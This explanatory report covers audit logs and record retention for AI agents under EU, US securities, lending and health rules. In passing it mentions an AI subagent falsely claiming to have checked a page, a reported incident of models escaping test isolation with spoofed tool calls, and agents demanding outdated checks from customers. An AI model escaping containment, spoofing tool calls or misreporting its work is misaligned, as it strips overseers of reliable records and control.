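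The fields below are one reasonable selection, not an official list. Several come from *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), which proposes a log format for coding agents. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, a software company.

| Event (illustrative number) | Fields to log | Question they answer |
|---|---|---|
| Request (1) | Run ID, user, time, exact text, uploaded files | Who wanted what? |
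| Rewritten prompt and plan (2) | Full text of each, time | Which instructions did the agent follow? |
| Model call (every call) | Model requested, exact version used, settings, version of the standing instructions | Had anyone changed the system? |
| Task given to a subagent, and its reply (6) | Subagent ID, parent ID, task, full reply | Which agent introduced an error? |
| Search (40) | Subagent ID, exact query, search service, results, time | What did the agent look for, and did it disclose anything confidential? |
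| Page opened (120) | Address, time, text received, hash, search that led there, any failure | What did the agent read? |
| Citation (25) | Sentence in the memo, page ID, passage | What is supposed to support this claim? |
| Draft (1) | Full text, hash, time | What did the analyst receive? |
| Human edit (2) | Editor, time, text before and after | Who changed the memo, and how? |
| Release (1) | Final text, hash, person, time | Which version did clients get? |

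Excluding the model calls, this makes 198 entries. Suppose a client complains that the memo did not mention a recent cut in the company's credit rating. The firm first searches the saved text of all 120 pages. If none of them mentions the cut, the 40 queries show whether the agent searched for one.

If one of the 95 uncited pages mentions the cut, the IDs lead to the subagent that opened the page. If that subagent's reply omits the cut, the information was lost when the subagent condensed its findings. If the reply includes it but the draft does not, the lead agent dropped it. If the draft includes it, the analyst deleted it in one of the two edits. Each case needs a different remedy, and a list of the 25 cited pages would not show which one occurred.

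The links between entries are as important as the entries themselves. When three subagents work at once, their searches and page visits are interleaved in the log, and without parent IDs nobody could tell which search served which task. Kainan and Hershman's format makes parent IDs and the model fields optional, and it lets a log refer to a document by its address without a hash. A firm could follow the format and still lack some of the facts it would need for this investigation.

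### What defeats reconstruction

A list of web addresses is not enough, because pages can change after a run and some sites show different text to different readers. Model versions are easier to overlook, because software often requests a model by a general name that the vendor can later point to a newer version. Kainan and Hershman therefore record the requested model and the model actually used in separate fields. In their example, the second field adds a date to the general name. One purpose of logging under Article 12 is to reveal substantial modifications, and a log with only the general name may not do so.

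Running the agent again does not fill these gaps, because its path varies from run to run. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. A second run may reach the same conclusion from different sources, and a different conclusion would not prove the first log false.

Even an exact repeat would not show whether the decision process was appropriate. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes records for replaying a decision from records for judging the process, which must also show, for instance, whether the right data was available and whether the model was fit for the task. By Solozobov's scoring, a system of fixed rules fully supplies five of the six kinds of evidence needed, and a system of AI agents supplies none. The scoring is theoretical and applies Solozobov's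 own framework, so it is weak evidence of how well any particular agent's log would perform. The worked log suggests that a provider can design a system of agents to supply at least part of the evidence.

When several agents share a task, the evidence of what they did is spread across their logs. Solozobov observes that in systems combining a model with fixed rules, gaps appear where subsystems log in different formats and keep their logs for different periods. A research agent that uses an outside search service and another company's model can have the same problem whenever work passes between them. Kaptein and colleagues note that a sequence of steps may amount to a breach even if no single agent breaks a rule, so an investigator may need all the agents' logs together.

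Kainan and Hershman also include the model's written reasoning in their session log. The reasoning may omit something that influenced the answer, but an investigator can check parts of it against the recorded actions. If it refers to three annual reports and the agent opened only one, the reasoning is wrong. If the log shows that the agent opened all three, they still may not have determined its conclusion.

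### Hashes, signatures and saved copies

A hash is a short string that software computes from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, and with a modern method nobody can in practice make a second file with the same hash. Suppose the agent opens the company's page on its debts at 10:14, and the firm saves the text and logs its hash. If the company later edits the page, the firm can produce the saved copy, and an examiner can recompute its hash to confirm that it matches the one in the log.

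The firm needs both the copy and the hash. A hash alone can show that a page has changed but not what it used to contain, and the firm could have altered an unprotected copy afterwards. It is better to hash the text the agent received than the whole web page, because a new advert would change the page's hash even if the article stayed the same.

Hashes can also protect the log itself. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering the 73rd of the 198 entries breaks its link to the 74th. But someone can cut off the last ten entries and leave a chain that still looks valid, and someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute every later hash. The firm can guard against both kinds of tampering by giving an outside party the final hash and the number of entries as soon as the run ends.

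A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for the record. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signed contents have not changed. Kainan and Hershman caution that a valid signature does not show that the record includes every relevant fact or that its statements are true, and that signing a record does not stop anyone from deleting it. The firm's signature would still be valid if the logging software had missed the second subagent's searches, or if the log included that subagent's false claim to have checked a page it never opened.

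The software that runs the agent's tools should therefore record each search and page visit directly, without relying on what the model reports. Kainan and Hershman recommend keeping session logs out of the agent's reach. They describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped the isolation of an internal test, and report that an independent review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

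Articles 12 and 19 do not mention hashes, signatures or any other protection against tampering. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists tamper-evident logs among the controls an assessor should check, but it takes this item from a manual for auditors. A provider can defend tamper-evident logging as good practice, and the clause on log protection in CEN's draft may give it a firmer basis.

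### Why a compliant log may not support a finding

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log can satisfy the recording duty and still fail to support a legal finding. The argument has six steps:

1. Regulators and courts often have to settle yes-or-no facts about particular events. Janssen's examples are whether protected data left a controlled environment, whether a person could have intervened, whether an information barrier held and whether an agent's delegated authority was valid when it acted.
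2. A record can answer such a question only if its contents determine the answer. If a breach and an innocent sequence of events would leave identical records, nobody can tell them apart from the record alone.
3. The answer depends on the legal category of each event, such as whether a document was confidential, and on how events relate, such as whether one text derives from another.
4. A bare log contains neither. It records an action, its time and whether the system permitted it.
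5. Article 12 does not expressly require categories or relations, so a bare log may meet at least part of the recording duty.
6. Such a log cannot establish the finding, however well the firm protects it from tampering. Nor can it show that effective human oversight under Article 14 was possible on that point.

For a broker-dealer, the most relevant example is the information barrier, which keeps confidential information about a pending deal away from staff who trade or advise clients. Suppose one of the memo's three subagents can read the firm's internal deal files. A bare log shows that the subagent opened a file at 10:20 and that the lead agent wrote a paragraph on the company's prospects at 10:45. The system permitted both actions. To find out whether deal information reached the memo, an examiner also needs to know that the file was confidential, that the memo was for clients, and whether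 the paragraph drew on the file.

A better log would label the file and the memo, and link each note to its source and each paragraph to the notes behind it. Janssen considers these labels and links necessary for a finding, but not sufficient. Janssen acknowledges that some summaries destroy the link to their sources, and that no log captures a person reading one screen and typing into another. Records can also carry false labels.

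One objection is that the argument is close to true by definition, since no one can use a record to answer a question that depends on facts missing from it. Its practical importance depends on how much real logs leave out. OpenAI's deep research output, for instance, includes the searches, and an examiner who reads a query containing a client's name can see that it is confidential without a label. Janssen concedes that the criterion may be trivial if the records firms already keep contain the necessary information.

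Courts can also look beyond the log by hearing the analyst, reading the firm's list of restricted files and drawing inferences from timing. In a civil case, they usually decide what is more likely than not, whereas Janssen's test requires a procedure that recovers the correct answer from the record. A judge might therefore find a log sufficient when combined with other evidence, even if it only raises a suspicion under Janssen's test.

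These objections weaken the point about categories more than the point about relations. A lawyer can decide years later whether a deal file was confidential at the time, as long as the firm saved it, but the link between a paragraph and the notes used to write it may be lost permanently if nobody recorded it. A provider with limited resources should therefore prioritize recording these links.

Janssen plans to test the criterion by giving three panels of experts the same cases. The first panel will see only actions, times and permissions. The second will also see how items derive from one another, and the third will see legal categories as well. If the first panel does as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion is wrong or trivial in that setting. The July 2026 report has no results yet.

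### Personal data and the case for fuller logs

Janssen also predicts diminishing returns from adding entries without categories or links. Larger logs usually contain more personal data, which remains subject to EU data protection law under Article 2(7) of the AI Act. The GDPR requires firms to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires.

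In the loan variant, an agent that searches for an applicant's name may open pages about someone else with the same name, or pages that mention the applicant's illness or relatives. If the bank saves every page, it builds a file on people who never applied for a loan and on matters that should not affect the decision. Thieves could steal the file, and anyone named in it could ask the bank for a copy of their data. The log also records how the bank's staff work, and the bank might be tempted to use that information for other purposes. According to VDE's summary, the ISO/IEC draft includes user IDs in the log only where privacy permits.

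The same file may be the applicant's best protection. An applicant who suspects that the agent relied on a namesake's bankruptcy needs the page that caused the mistake. Deleting that page protects the namesake's privacy but also shields the bank from scrutiny. CEN's draft rule on irreversible harm also points towards longer retention, because people may discover a harm long after the run.

For the first six months, the AI Act and the GDPR are fairly easy to reconcile. The GDPR lets a firm process data to meet a legal duty to keep it, and the right to erasure does not apply to data the firm needs for that duty. But the duty covers only logs that serve the purposes in Article 12 of the AI Act, so a bank could not rely on it to keep everything the agent downloaded. After six months, the bank needs another reason to keep the data, such as a financial record-keeping rule or a likely legal claim.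 This is an inference from reading the two laws together, and a data protection authority could take a stricter view.

A provider can reduce the conflict by storing the log in two parts. One part holds the IDs, times, model versions, links and hashes, and the bank keeps it for the full period. The other holds the page texts and search queries, encrypted with a separate key for each run. When the bank destroys a run's key, nobody can read that run's texts and queries, but the hash chain stays intact. Someone could still identify a hashed name by trying likely names until one matched, so the software should add a secret random value before hashing short pieces of data.

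The retention period is hardest to set for pages the agent read but did not cite. These pages are the most likely to contain irrelevant personal data, but they are also the only evidence of what the agent read and ignored. A lender could keep their text until the applicant's deadline to complain has passed, then delete it unless a complaint is pending.

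## Financial records: which prompts, searches and drafts must be kept

The AI Act specifies what a high-risk system must be able to log, while US securities law lists the documents that a firm must make or keep, whether a person or a program wrote them. The lists don't mention AI agents, so a broker-dealer has to compare every document from an agent's run, from the analyst's prompt to the final memo, with categories that regulators devised for orders, letters and office memos.

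### What makes something a required record

Two SEC rules under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 set the basic duties. Rule 17a-3 lists records that a broker-dealer must create, mainly about money, trades and customer accounts. It appears in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations) as *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. Rule 17a-4 sets out what a broker-dealer must preserve and for how long.

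Two of its entries could apply to a memo for clients. Paragraph (a)(20) requires evidence that the firm follows any rule requiring a principal (a registered supervisor) to approve material for the public. Paragraph (a)(35) requires a record of the information the firm collects from and gives to retail customers under the SEC's rule on recommendations. No entry mentions searches, notes or drafts.

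Rule 17a-4 covers much more of an analyst's daily work. Paragraph (b)(4) (eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*) requires a broker-dealer to preserve the communications it receives and sends "relating to its business as such", including inter-office memoranda and any approvals of what it sends. This requirement applies regardless of how much a document influenced a decision. A firm must therefore keep an email telling a colleague that a memo looks fine, but it might not have to keep a private spreadsheet that determined the memo's main conclusion.

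FINRA's *4511. General Requirements* sets a default retention period of six years for records that FINRA's rules require without saying how long to keep them. It adds no new category of records, so it does not by itself require firms to keep an agent's log. It also requires firms to store the records that FINRA's rules require in formats that Rule 17a-4 allows.

Investment advisers, who advise clients on securities for a fee, follow Rule 204-2 under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Many firms are registered as both advisers and broker-dealers. The adviser rule, in eCFR's *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers*, covers written communications on a few subjects, including any recommendation or advice that the adviser gives or proposes to give. Two further paragraphs could affect a research agent:

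- Under (a)(11), an adviser that sends ten or more people a circular recommending a specific security, without stating its reasons, must write a memorandum of those reasons. An agent's log could help the adviser write it but would not replace it.
- Under (a)(16), an adviser that publishes performance figures must keep the working papers needed to demonstrate the calculation. If an agent works out that the adviser's past recommendations returned 9% a year, the adviser has to keep enough of that work for someone to check the 9%.

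The periods differ by record and by type of firm.

| Record | Provision | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Broker-dealer's business communications and their approvals | 17a-4(b)(4) | 3 years |
| Daily trading records and ledgers | 17a-4(a) | 6 years |
| Information exchanged with a retail customer under the rule on recommendations | 17a-4(e)(5) | 6 years after the account closes or the exchange takes place, whichever is earlier |
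| Compliance and supervisory manuals | 17a-4(e)(7) | 3 years after the firm stops using them |
| Records under FINRA rules that state no period | 4511(b) | 6 years |
| Adviser's communications about advice | 204-2(a)(7) | 5 years from the end of the fiscal year of the last entry |
| Adviser's circulars and performance working papers | 204-2(a)(11) and (16) | 5 years from the end of the fiscal year of last publication |

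### The two permitted forms of electronic storage

Under Rule 17a-4(f), a broker-dealer can store required records electronically in a format that nobody can overwrite or erase. It can instead use a rewriteable system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, identifies the person responsible where applicable, and allows the firm to re-create the original.

If an employee tried to change the fall in the company's debt from 12% to 21% in the stored memo, the first kind of system would prevent the change. The second would allow it but record when it happened and who made it, and the firm could still produce the original version. A hash chain alone would not be enough for the second option, because it cannot restore the original.

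"Audit trail" here covers only what happens to a record after the firm stores it, so a system can comply fully without containing any evidence of how the agent arrived at 12%.

Both kinds of system need a backup or equivalent protection, and the firm must be able to give examiners a readable record immediately. Advisers need procedures that reasonably safeguard electronic records from loss, alteration or destruction, but they don't have to choose one of the two broker-dealer formats.

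If an outside company holds a broker-dealer's required records, Rule 17a-4(i) requires that company to file a signed undertaking with the SEC. In the standard version, the company acknowledges that the records belong to the broker-dealer and promises to let the SEC examine them. A lighter version is available if the broker-dealer can access its records without the company's help. SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, complained in a 2025 letter to the SEC, *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, that some cloud providers refuse to file the undertaking.

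A research agent's vendor may not want to become a record-keeper and may delete its logs within weeks. In practice, the broker-dealer should export whatever it must keep to its own compliant system soon after each run. It remains responsible for those records wherever they are, even if it has a contract with the vendor to keep them.

### Whether a prompt is a search or a message

Firms must keep the email that carries the memo to clients, but it is disputed whether they must also keep what the analyst typed to the agent and what came back. Saurack (2026), in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, describes the choice as whether to treat this exchange as a search query or as a communication with a colleague. Firms have not historically had to keep internet searches as records, but Rule 17a-4 covers internal messages.

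*AI Prompts and Responses*, a June 2026 article by Diamond and Sheridan, gives the example of a compliance officer who uses a personal ChatGPT account to draft a supervisory procedure, which the firm adopts. The procedure turns out to lack key elements. When FINRA asks who wrote it, the officer has kept neither the prompts nor the responses, so the firm cannot show what the officer asked for or checked.

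The best argument against retention is that a prompt is a command to software. An analyst who queries a database or tells a spreadsheet to add a column has not communicated with anyone, and firms do not keep those commands as correspondence. On this view, the same is true of a command written in ordinary English. SIFMA takes this position and has asked the SEC to exclude all inputs to and outputs from AI tools.

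SIFMA's stated reason is that these are not communications between natural persons. That reason fits the amendment it proposes, which would limit the duty largely to messages between people. The current rule covers communications that the firm sends or receives, with no requirement that the other party be a person.

Diamond and Sheridan also consider whether the words "business as such" could exclude some prompts, such as those about compliance procedures. Such an exclusion would not help the broker-dealer in the finance case, because writing about securities for clients is part of its business. It may not help much with compliance work either. In February 2026, a federal trial court in Illinois rejected Arete Wealth Management's argument that it did not have to keep certain text messages about compliance and outside sales.

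The argument for keeping prompts and responses starts from the rule's purpose. Diamond and Sheridan compare them to internal memoranda or working papers, which can show what the firm intended and how carefully it worked. If firms could delete them, staff could hide shortcuts from an examiner. But paragraph (b)(4) does not require firms to keep a record just because it would be useful. The analyst's private spreadsheet might be just as revealing, and the paragraph does not cover it unless the analyst sends it to someone.

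Two other arguments for retention are weaker. One is that a prompt to a commercial service is an indirect communication with the service's employees, who may review it. The same is true of many internet searches, so this argument would require firms to keep those too, which is too broad. The other relies on FINRA's published answers about advertising, which apply the same standards to a firm whether a person or an AI system wrote the material. Those answers cover material that firms distribute or make available to investors, and do not address prompts used only in an analyst's own work.

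A comparison with outsourcing makes a stronger case. If the analyst had emailed an outside research company to order the same memo, the broker-dealer would have to keep both the order and the memo. An agent run by an outside vendor receives much the same instructions and returns much the same document. An opponent could reply that if the broker-dealer ran the agent on its own computers, nothing would pass between the firm and anyone else. The duty to keep records would then depend on where the software runs, which is hard to justify, but the wording of the rule does not rule it out.

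Neither the SEC nor FINRA had answered the question when Saurack wrote in July 2026, and neither appears to have done so by early December. A rule change could make the question less important. Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* reports that the SEC's agenda includes possible changes to broker-dealer record-keeping, though the SEC does not seem to have published any proposed text yet. WatersTechnology's *Are recordkeeping rules ripe for updates?* notes that some in the industry hope for relief.

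The risk of deleting prompts depends partly on enforcement policy, which may change after a firm has deleted them. According to SIFMA, the SEC brought more than 90 cases over "off-channel" messages, such as business texts that staff sent outside approved systems, and imposed more than $2.2 billion in penalties. Diamond and Sheridan think large cases over AI prompts are unlikely under the current Commission, but warn that a later administration could take a different approach.

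Diamond and Sheridan suggest that firms wanting to take little compliance risk allow only approved AI services that keep prompts and responses. Saurack would treat any AI interaction tied to customer information as a record by default, and says that firms are moving towards keeping these logs, but gives no figures.

### What FINRA's reports say about logs and agents

Commentators most often cite FINRA's 2026 oversight report as the source of a duty to keep prompts. Its chapter on generative AI, *GenAI*, contains both duties and suggestions, and words them differently. The duties are existing ones under FINRA's rules and the securities laws, including those on supervision, communications, record-keeping and fair dealing, which still apply when firms use AI.

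FINRA lists ongoing monitoring of prompts, responses and outputs among the things firms "may want to consider". It says this "may include" keeping logs of prompts and outputs, so that the firm can trace problems and account for its use of AI. It also mentions recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people review outputs. Logs are thus one example of how to carry out an optional practice, and the chapter sets no retention period or storage format for them.

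FINRA's wording on agents is just as cautious. After listing the risks, FINRA prescribes no specific controls but suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put human oversight, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict its behaviour.

Some commentary makes the AI chapter of FINRA's 2026 report sound firmer than it is. RegTech Analyst's *GenAI governance tops FINRA’s 2026 agenda*, which relays the views of the compliance vendor Theta Lake, describes AI governance as one of two "live supervisory expectations" that require demonstrable controls and documentation. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, says the chapter sets out expectations for governance, testing and monitoring, though its own advice is mostly about what firms "may consider". FINRA calls the annual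 report a "resource or library of information".

The report did not create a separate offence of failing to store prompts, but a firm with no logs may still struggle to show that its supervision is adequate under Rule 3110.

FINRA's suggestion that firms might store prompts for troubleshooting would be odd if it thought every prompt was already a required record. This is only mild evidence in the dispute about prompts, because FINRA could believe that some prompts are records and still recommend keeping the rest.

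FINRA's later publications have not settled the matter. Ruppert's post on agents, published on 27 January 2026 according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026), describes six kinds of agent that firms are exploring, including agents for fraud detection and trade execution. It has no separate category for research agents. The closest is the conversational agent, which can combine information from several systems to answer a user. According to its disclaimer, the post offers no new interpretations of existing requirements, so nobody can use it to decide what "communications" means in Rule 17a-4.

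The 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, seems to be more specific. According to Almazora, FINRA's suggested practices for agents now include detailed activity logs, narrow system access that excludes trading and payment systems, and clear authority to shut an agent down. A quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. Almazora presents the practices as suggestions, so FINRA still only recommends a detailed log, and no rule expressly requires one.

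Rule 17a-4(j) requires a broker-dealer to give the SEC both the records it must preserve and any other records that are subject to examination. A firm that chooses to store every prompt should therefore assume that an examiner can read them, including any in which an analyst asked for a more positive version of a memo.

### The finance case, item by item

The table applies these rules to the memo on the listed company. The adviser column shows what changes if the firm also acts as an investment adviser and the memo gives advice.

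| Item | Must a broker-dealer keep it? | Must an adviser keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's prompt | Unsettled | Unsettled, for the same reason |
| List of the agent's searches | Probably not on its own | Only if it is needed to support a published performance figure |
| Discarded draft | Yes if the analyst sent it to anyone; otherwise unsettled | Yes if the adviser sent it to a client; less clear if it stayed inside the firm |
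| Final memo | Yes, once the firm sends it | Yes, once the adviser sends it |
| Email to a client | Yes | Yes |

The case for keeping the list of searches is weaker than the case for keeping the prompt. Even if the analyst's request resembles a message to a colleague, the 40 queries the agent then sends to a search service resemble ordinary internet searches. However, OpenAI's deep research output includes the searches along with the finished text, so a firm that treats the agent's output as a communication received would have to keep the list too. The subagents' messages to one another would be required records only if a regulator went further and treated an exchange between two programs as an inter-office communication.

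Whether a firm must keep a discarded draft depends more on whether it was circulated than on its quality. If the analyst reads the agent's first draft and deletes it, the only question is whether an agent's output counts as a communication. If the analyst first emails it to a colleague to ask whether it is too gloomy, the draft and the email are both inter-office communications, and the firm must keep them for three years. The same applies if a principal rejects the draft by email, because the rejection is itself a message about the business, even though Rule 17a-4(b)(4) mentions only approvals.

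FINRA Rule 2210, on communications with the public, applies to the final memo. For material that goes to retail or institutional investors generally, the firm's file must identify any principal who approved it and give the source of any statistical table, chart or graph. If the memo contains a chart of the company's debt, the firm must record the source of the figures. This is the closest the broker-dealer rules come to requiring firms to keep part of the agent's evidence, and it does not cover figures in the text.

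AI-generated content such as this email can be correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication, depending on its audience and distribution, as Plyler (2025) explains in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI*. Under Rule 2210, written material for 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days is correspondence, and anything that reaches more of them is a retail communication, which a principal must generally approve before use. The category affects review more than retention, because the firm must keep all three kinds for at least three years. If the email also contains information that the SEC's rule on recommendations requires the firm to give a retail customer, the six-year period may apply to that information.

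A broker-dealer could avoid most of these distinctions by exporting each run's prompts, searches and outputs to its compliant system and keeping them for three years, or five if it is also an adviser. This would mean more storage, more confidential material to protect, and more for an examiner or an opposing lawyer to read. A firm that finds this excessive could most easily justify leaving out the agent's own search queries, and would find it hardest to justify leaving out prompts on which an analyst based a client memo.

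### The same memo under EU rules

In the EU, the main record-keeping duties for investment firms come from MiFID II, a 2014 directive, and a 2017 regulation that supplements it. Article 16(6) of the directive requires firms to keep enough records of their services, activities and transactions for a regulator to check compliance. Article 16(7) also requires records of telephone calls and electronic communications that relate to client orders or the firm's own trading, even if no trade follows. Firms must keep the Article 16(7) records for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks.

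The 2017 regulation's list of minimum records includes each item of investment research that the firm issues, so a European firm would also have to keep the final memo if it qualifies as research. The analyst's prompt probably falls outside Article 16(7) because it does not concern a client's order, and the minimum list does not mention working material. But the general duty in Article 16(6) does not depend on whether a prompt counts as a "communication", so a national regulator could ask for the agent's records on the ground that it cannot check the firm's research without them.

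### Why a loan refusal needs more than a log

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns down a loan applicant to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026, *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*). Specific reasons let an applicant correct a mistake, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, and make it harder for a lender to hide discrimination.

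The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied this standard to AI in Circular 2023-03. It said that a lender using a complex model could not simply tick a reason on the regulation's sample form unless that reason was specific and accurate for the applicant. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 along with other guidance, apparently including a 2022 circular on complex algorithms. Lenders and their advisers should therefore stop citing either as current guidance. The duty to give specific, accurate reasons comes from Regulation B, and Guda and colleagues report that the CFPB's 2026 amendments left it unchanged, so a lender still cannot excuse a vague notice by saying that its software is too complicated to explain.

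An activity log may not contain the reasons for a decision. Suppose an agent opens 30 pages about a loan applicant, including a court judgment and a page about a recent job change. Its report mentions both, and a loan officer refuses the application. The log shows when the agent opened each page and what it wrote, but not whether the officer refused because of the judgment, the job change or something else in the report. If the officer relied on the judgment but the refusal notice cites unstable employment, the notice is inaccurate, and the applicant never learns that the judgment may concern someone else with the same name.

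Guda and colleagues had a related problem when they deployed agents to check the identities of new customers for a consumer credit product. The system recorded the agents' tool calls, but nobody could trace those calls to the cases they had helped to decide. Internal audits and observation of the running system revealed this problem, not simulated attacks. They also revealed that the agents kept applying an outdated policy and asked customers for checks that were no longer needed. None of the agent frameworks the team used could, without extra work, produce a record of each decision that would support a refusal notice. This is a single deployment described by the consultants who built it, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

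They propose attaching one case number to every step and recording each model call and what passes between agents. In the example, the lender could then trace the court judgment from the page to the subagent's notes and into the report, but the records would not show how much weight the judgment carried. If the agent itself labels the applicant "high risk", the lender needs to know what produced the label, and the model's own explanation may be wrong.

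A lender is more likely to give accurate reasons if the agent only reports facts with their sources, and an officer or a fixed scoring rule makes the decision. The officer should write down the principal reasons at the time and link each to the finding behind it. The accuracy of these reasons still depends on the officer's honesty and self-knowledge, since an alarming sentence elsewhere in the report may have influenced the officer without their realising it.

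For consumer credit, Regulation B also generally requires a lender to keep, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of its decision, the application, the recorded information used to evaluate it, and the statement of reasons. The agent's report would count as information used, and the pages supporting the facts the officer relied on probably would too. Without links from the reasons to those pages, the lender would have to keep all 30 pages to be sure of keeping the right ones.

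## Health records: patient-data access and documented literature searches

In health care, "audit trail" can mean three different records. An access log shows who opened a patient's data. A change history shows who created or altered data that a regulator relies on, such as the results of a drug trial. A search record shows how someone searched for and selected published studies. Separate rules govern each record, and an organisation can keep one properly without having the others.

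Suppose the hospital's agent recommends a drug that harms a patient with weak kidneys. The access log can show whether the agent opened the patient's latest kidney test. The search record can show whether the agent looked for studies on kidney disease, or found one and left it out. If someone had altered the test result beforehand, the hospital would need an edit history to discover the change.

### Access logs under HIPAA

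The main US rules on access logs are in the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The rule applies to health plans, most health care providers and their business associates, which are companies that handle patient data for them. A vendor whose AI agent receives patient data from a hospital is normally a business associate, so it needs a contract with the hospital and must follow the Security Rule itself.

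Paragraph (b) of eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic patient data. Section 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D) also requires procedures for regularly reviewing records of that activity, such as audit logs and access reports. A hospital that collects logs but has no procedure for reviewing them therefore violates the second requirement.

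The rule does not specify what data to log or how often to review it, and each organisation must decide from its own risk analysis. This is according to what appears to be commentary from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, reproduced by the security vendor Ordr. HHS first proposed a longer list of technical mechanisms, with audit trails and event reporting as separate items for data sent over networks. It consolidated them in the final rule, as its explanation in Bricker's *HIPAA Security Regulations* shows.

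The words "contain or use" cover the agent as well as the hospital's health-record software. Patient data can end up in the agent's prompt, notes, drafts and web searches. If the agent leaks a patient's name and diagnosis in a search, the health-record log will show only that the chart was accessed in the ordinary way, so the hospital also needs the agent's own log. The hospital has to protect that log too, because the log contains patient data.

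### Whose login the agent uses

Suppose a physician asks an agent about one patient, and the agent opens 60 items in the chart within a minute. If the agent uses the physician's login, the log shows that the physician opened them. A reviewer can't tell the agent's activity from the physician's, and the speed may trigger a false alarm about snooping. If the agent also opens the chart of another patient with the same name, the log shows that the physician opened that chart too, and the physician may not know it happened.

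If the agent uses a shared vendor account, the hospital's log shows that the vendor's software opened the chart, but not who asked it to. To find out, the hospital must match its log to the vendor's by time, which may not work if two physicians were using the agent at the same time.

The Security Rule's access standard covers "persons or software programs" with access rights, though the rule does not mention AI agents. The rule also requires a unique name or number for tracking each user's identity, and procedures to verify that a person or entity seeking access is who or what it claims to be. An agent that logs in with a physician's password fits these requirements poorly. A hospital could argue that software running in a physician's session has always counted as the physician's activity, but this argument is stronger for a button the physician clicks to summarise a chart than for an agent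 that decides for itself which items, or which patients' charts, to open.

On the safer reading, the agent should have its own identity, and each log entry should also name the physician it acted for. Including the run's ID lets the hospital match its log entries to the vendor's without guessing from timestamps. The rule does not expressly require any of these fields.

### Whether HIPAA requires six years of access logs

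HIPAA's text does not require organisations to keep all access logs for six years, though compliance material often claims it does. HHS warns that the rule's text takes precedence even over the department's own published summary.

The six-year period comes from section 164.316(b). It covers the policies and procedures an organisation adopts to comply with the Security Rule, and written records of any action, activity or assessment the rule requires the organisation to document. The period runs from the date a document was created or the date it was last in effect, whichever is later.

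Section 164.316(b) applies only where the Security Rule requires documentation. The audit-control standard, section 164.312(b), requires a mechanism for recording and examining activity, but it does not say that every log entry counts as required documentation. Supporters of applying section 164.316(b) to logs can argue that a log is a written record of activity that organisations must record. However, a secondary summary, D3Rx's *HIPAA Audit Controls Standard (45 CFR 164.312(b))*, also finds that the rule does not specify which events to log or what to retain.

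Log entries that form part of a security incident file need to be kept for six years, because the rule requires organisations to document incidents and their outcomes. A hospital may also want to keep ordinary entries for that long, because HHS has six years to begin a penalty case and patients can ask for a list of certain disclosures over the previous six years. State law or a contract may set a longer period.

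A hospital can therefore choose a shorter period for routine entries if its risk analysis supports it. The policy that sets this period must itself be kept until six years after it stops applying. Before deleting anything, the hospital should check that its vendor's logs, which may last only weeks, also meet the policy.

HHS published a proposed update to the Security Rule on 6 January 2025, but the rule's technical safeguards remain as HHS last amended them in 2013. The proposal would require, with few exceptions, safeguards such as encryption, which organisations can now replace with a reasonable alternative. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government has moved the expected completion date from May 2026 to July 2027 and now calls the project a "long-term action". Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA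 Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes that such dates are only projections, but takes the new one as a sign that HHS still intends to finalise changes.

### Change histories for research data

Part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, FDA's main rule on electronic records, applies to a record if another FDA rule (which practitioners call a "predicate rule") already requires it, or if a company submits it to FDA under the statutes the agency administers. Part 11 does not make an agent's log a required record. Predicate rules include section 312.62, which requires researchers in drug trials to keep case histories of their patients, and section 314.80, which requires drug companies to keep records of adverse reactions.

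Where Part 11 applies, section 11.10(e) requires a secure, computer-generated and time-stamped audit trail of operators' entries and actions that create, modify or delete electronic records. A change must not hide the earlier value, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. Some checklists add items that section 11.10(e) does not mention. For example, Pharmaguideline's *Audit Trail Requirements in Pharmaceuticals* (2014) includes the reason for each change and failed login attempts.

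In a 2003 guidance document, FDA said it would generally use enforcement discretion over Part 11's specific audit-trail requirement but would continue to enforce the predicate rules. It also advised companies to base their decisions about audit trails on risk. A company without a change history may therefore avoid a Part 11 charge but still be unable to show an inspector that its trial data are reliable.

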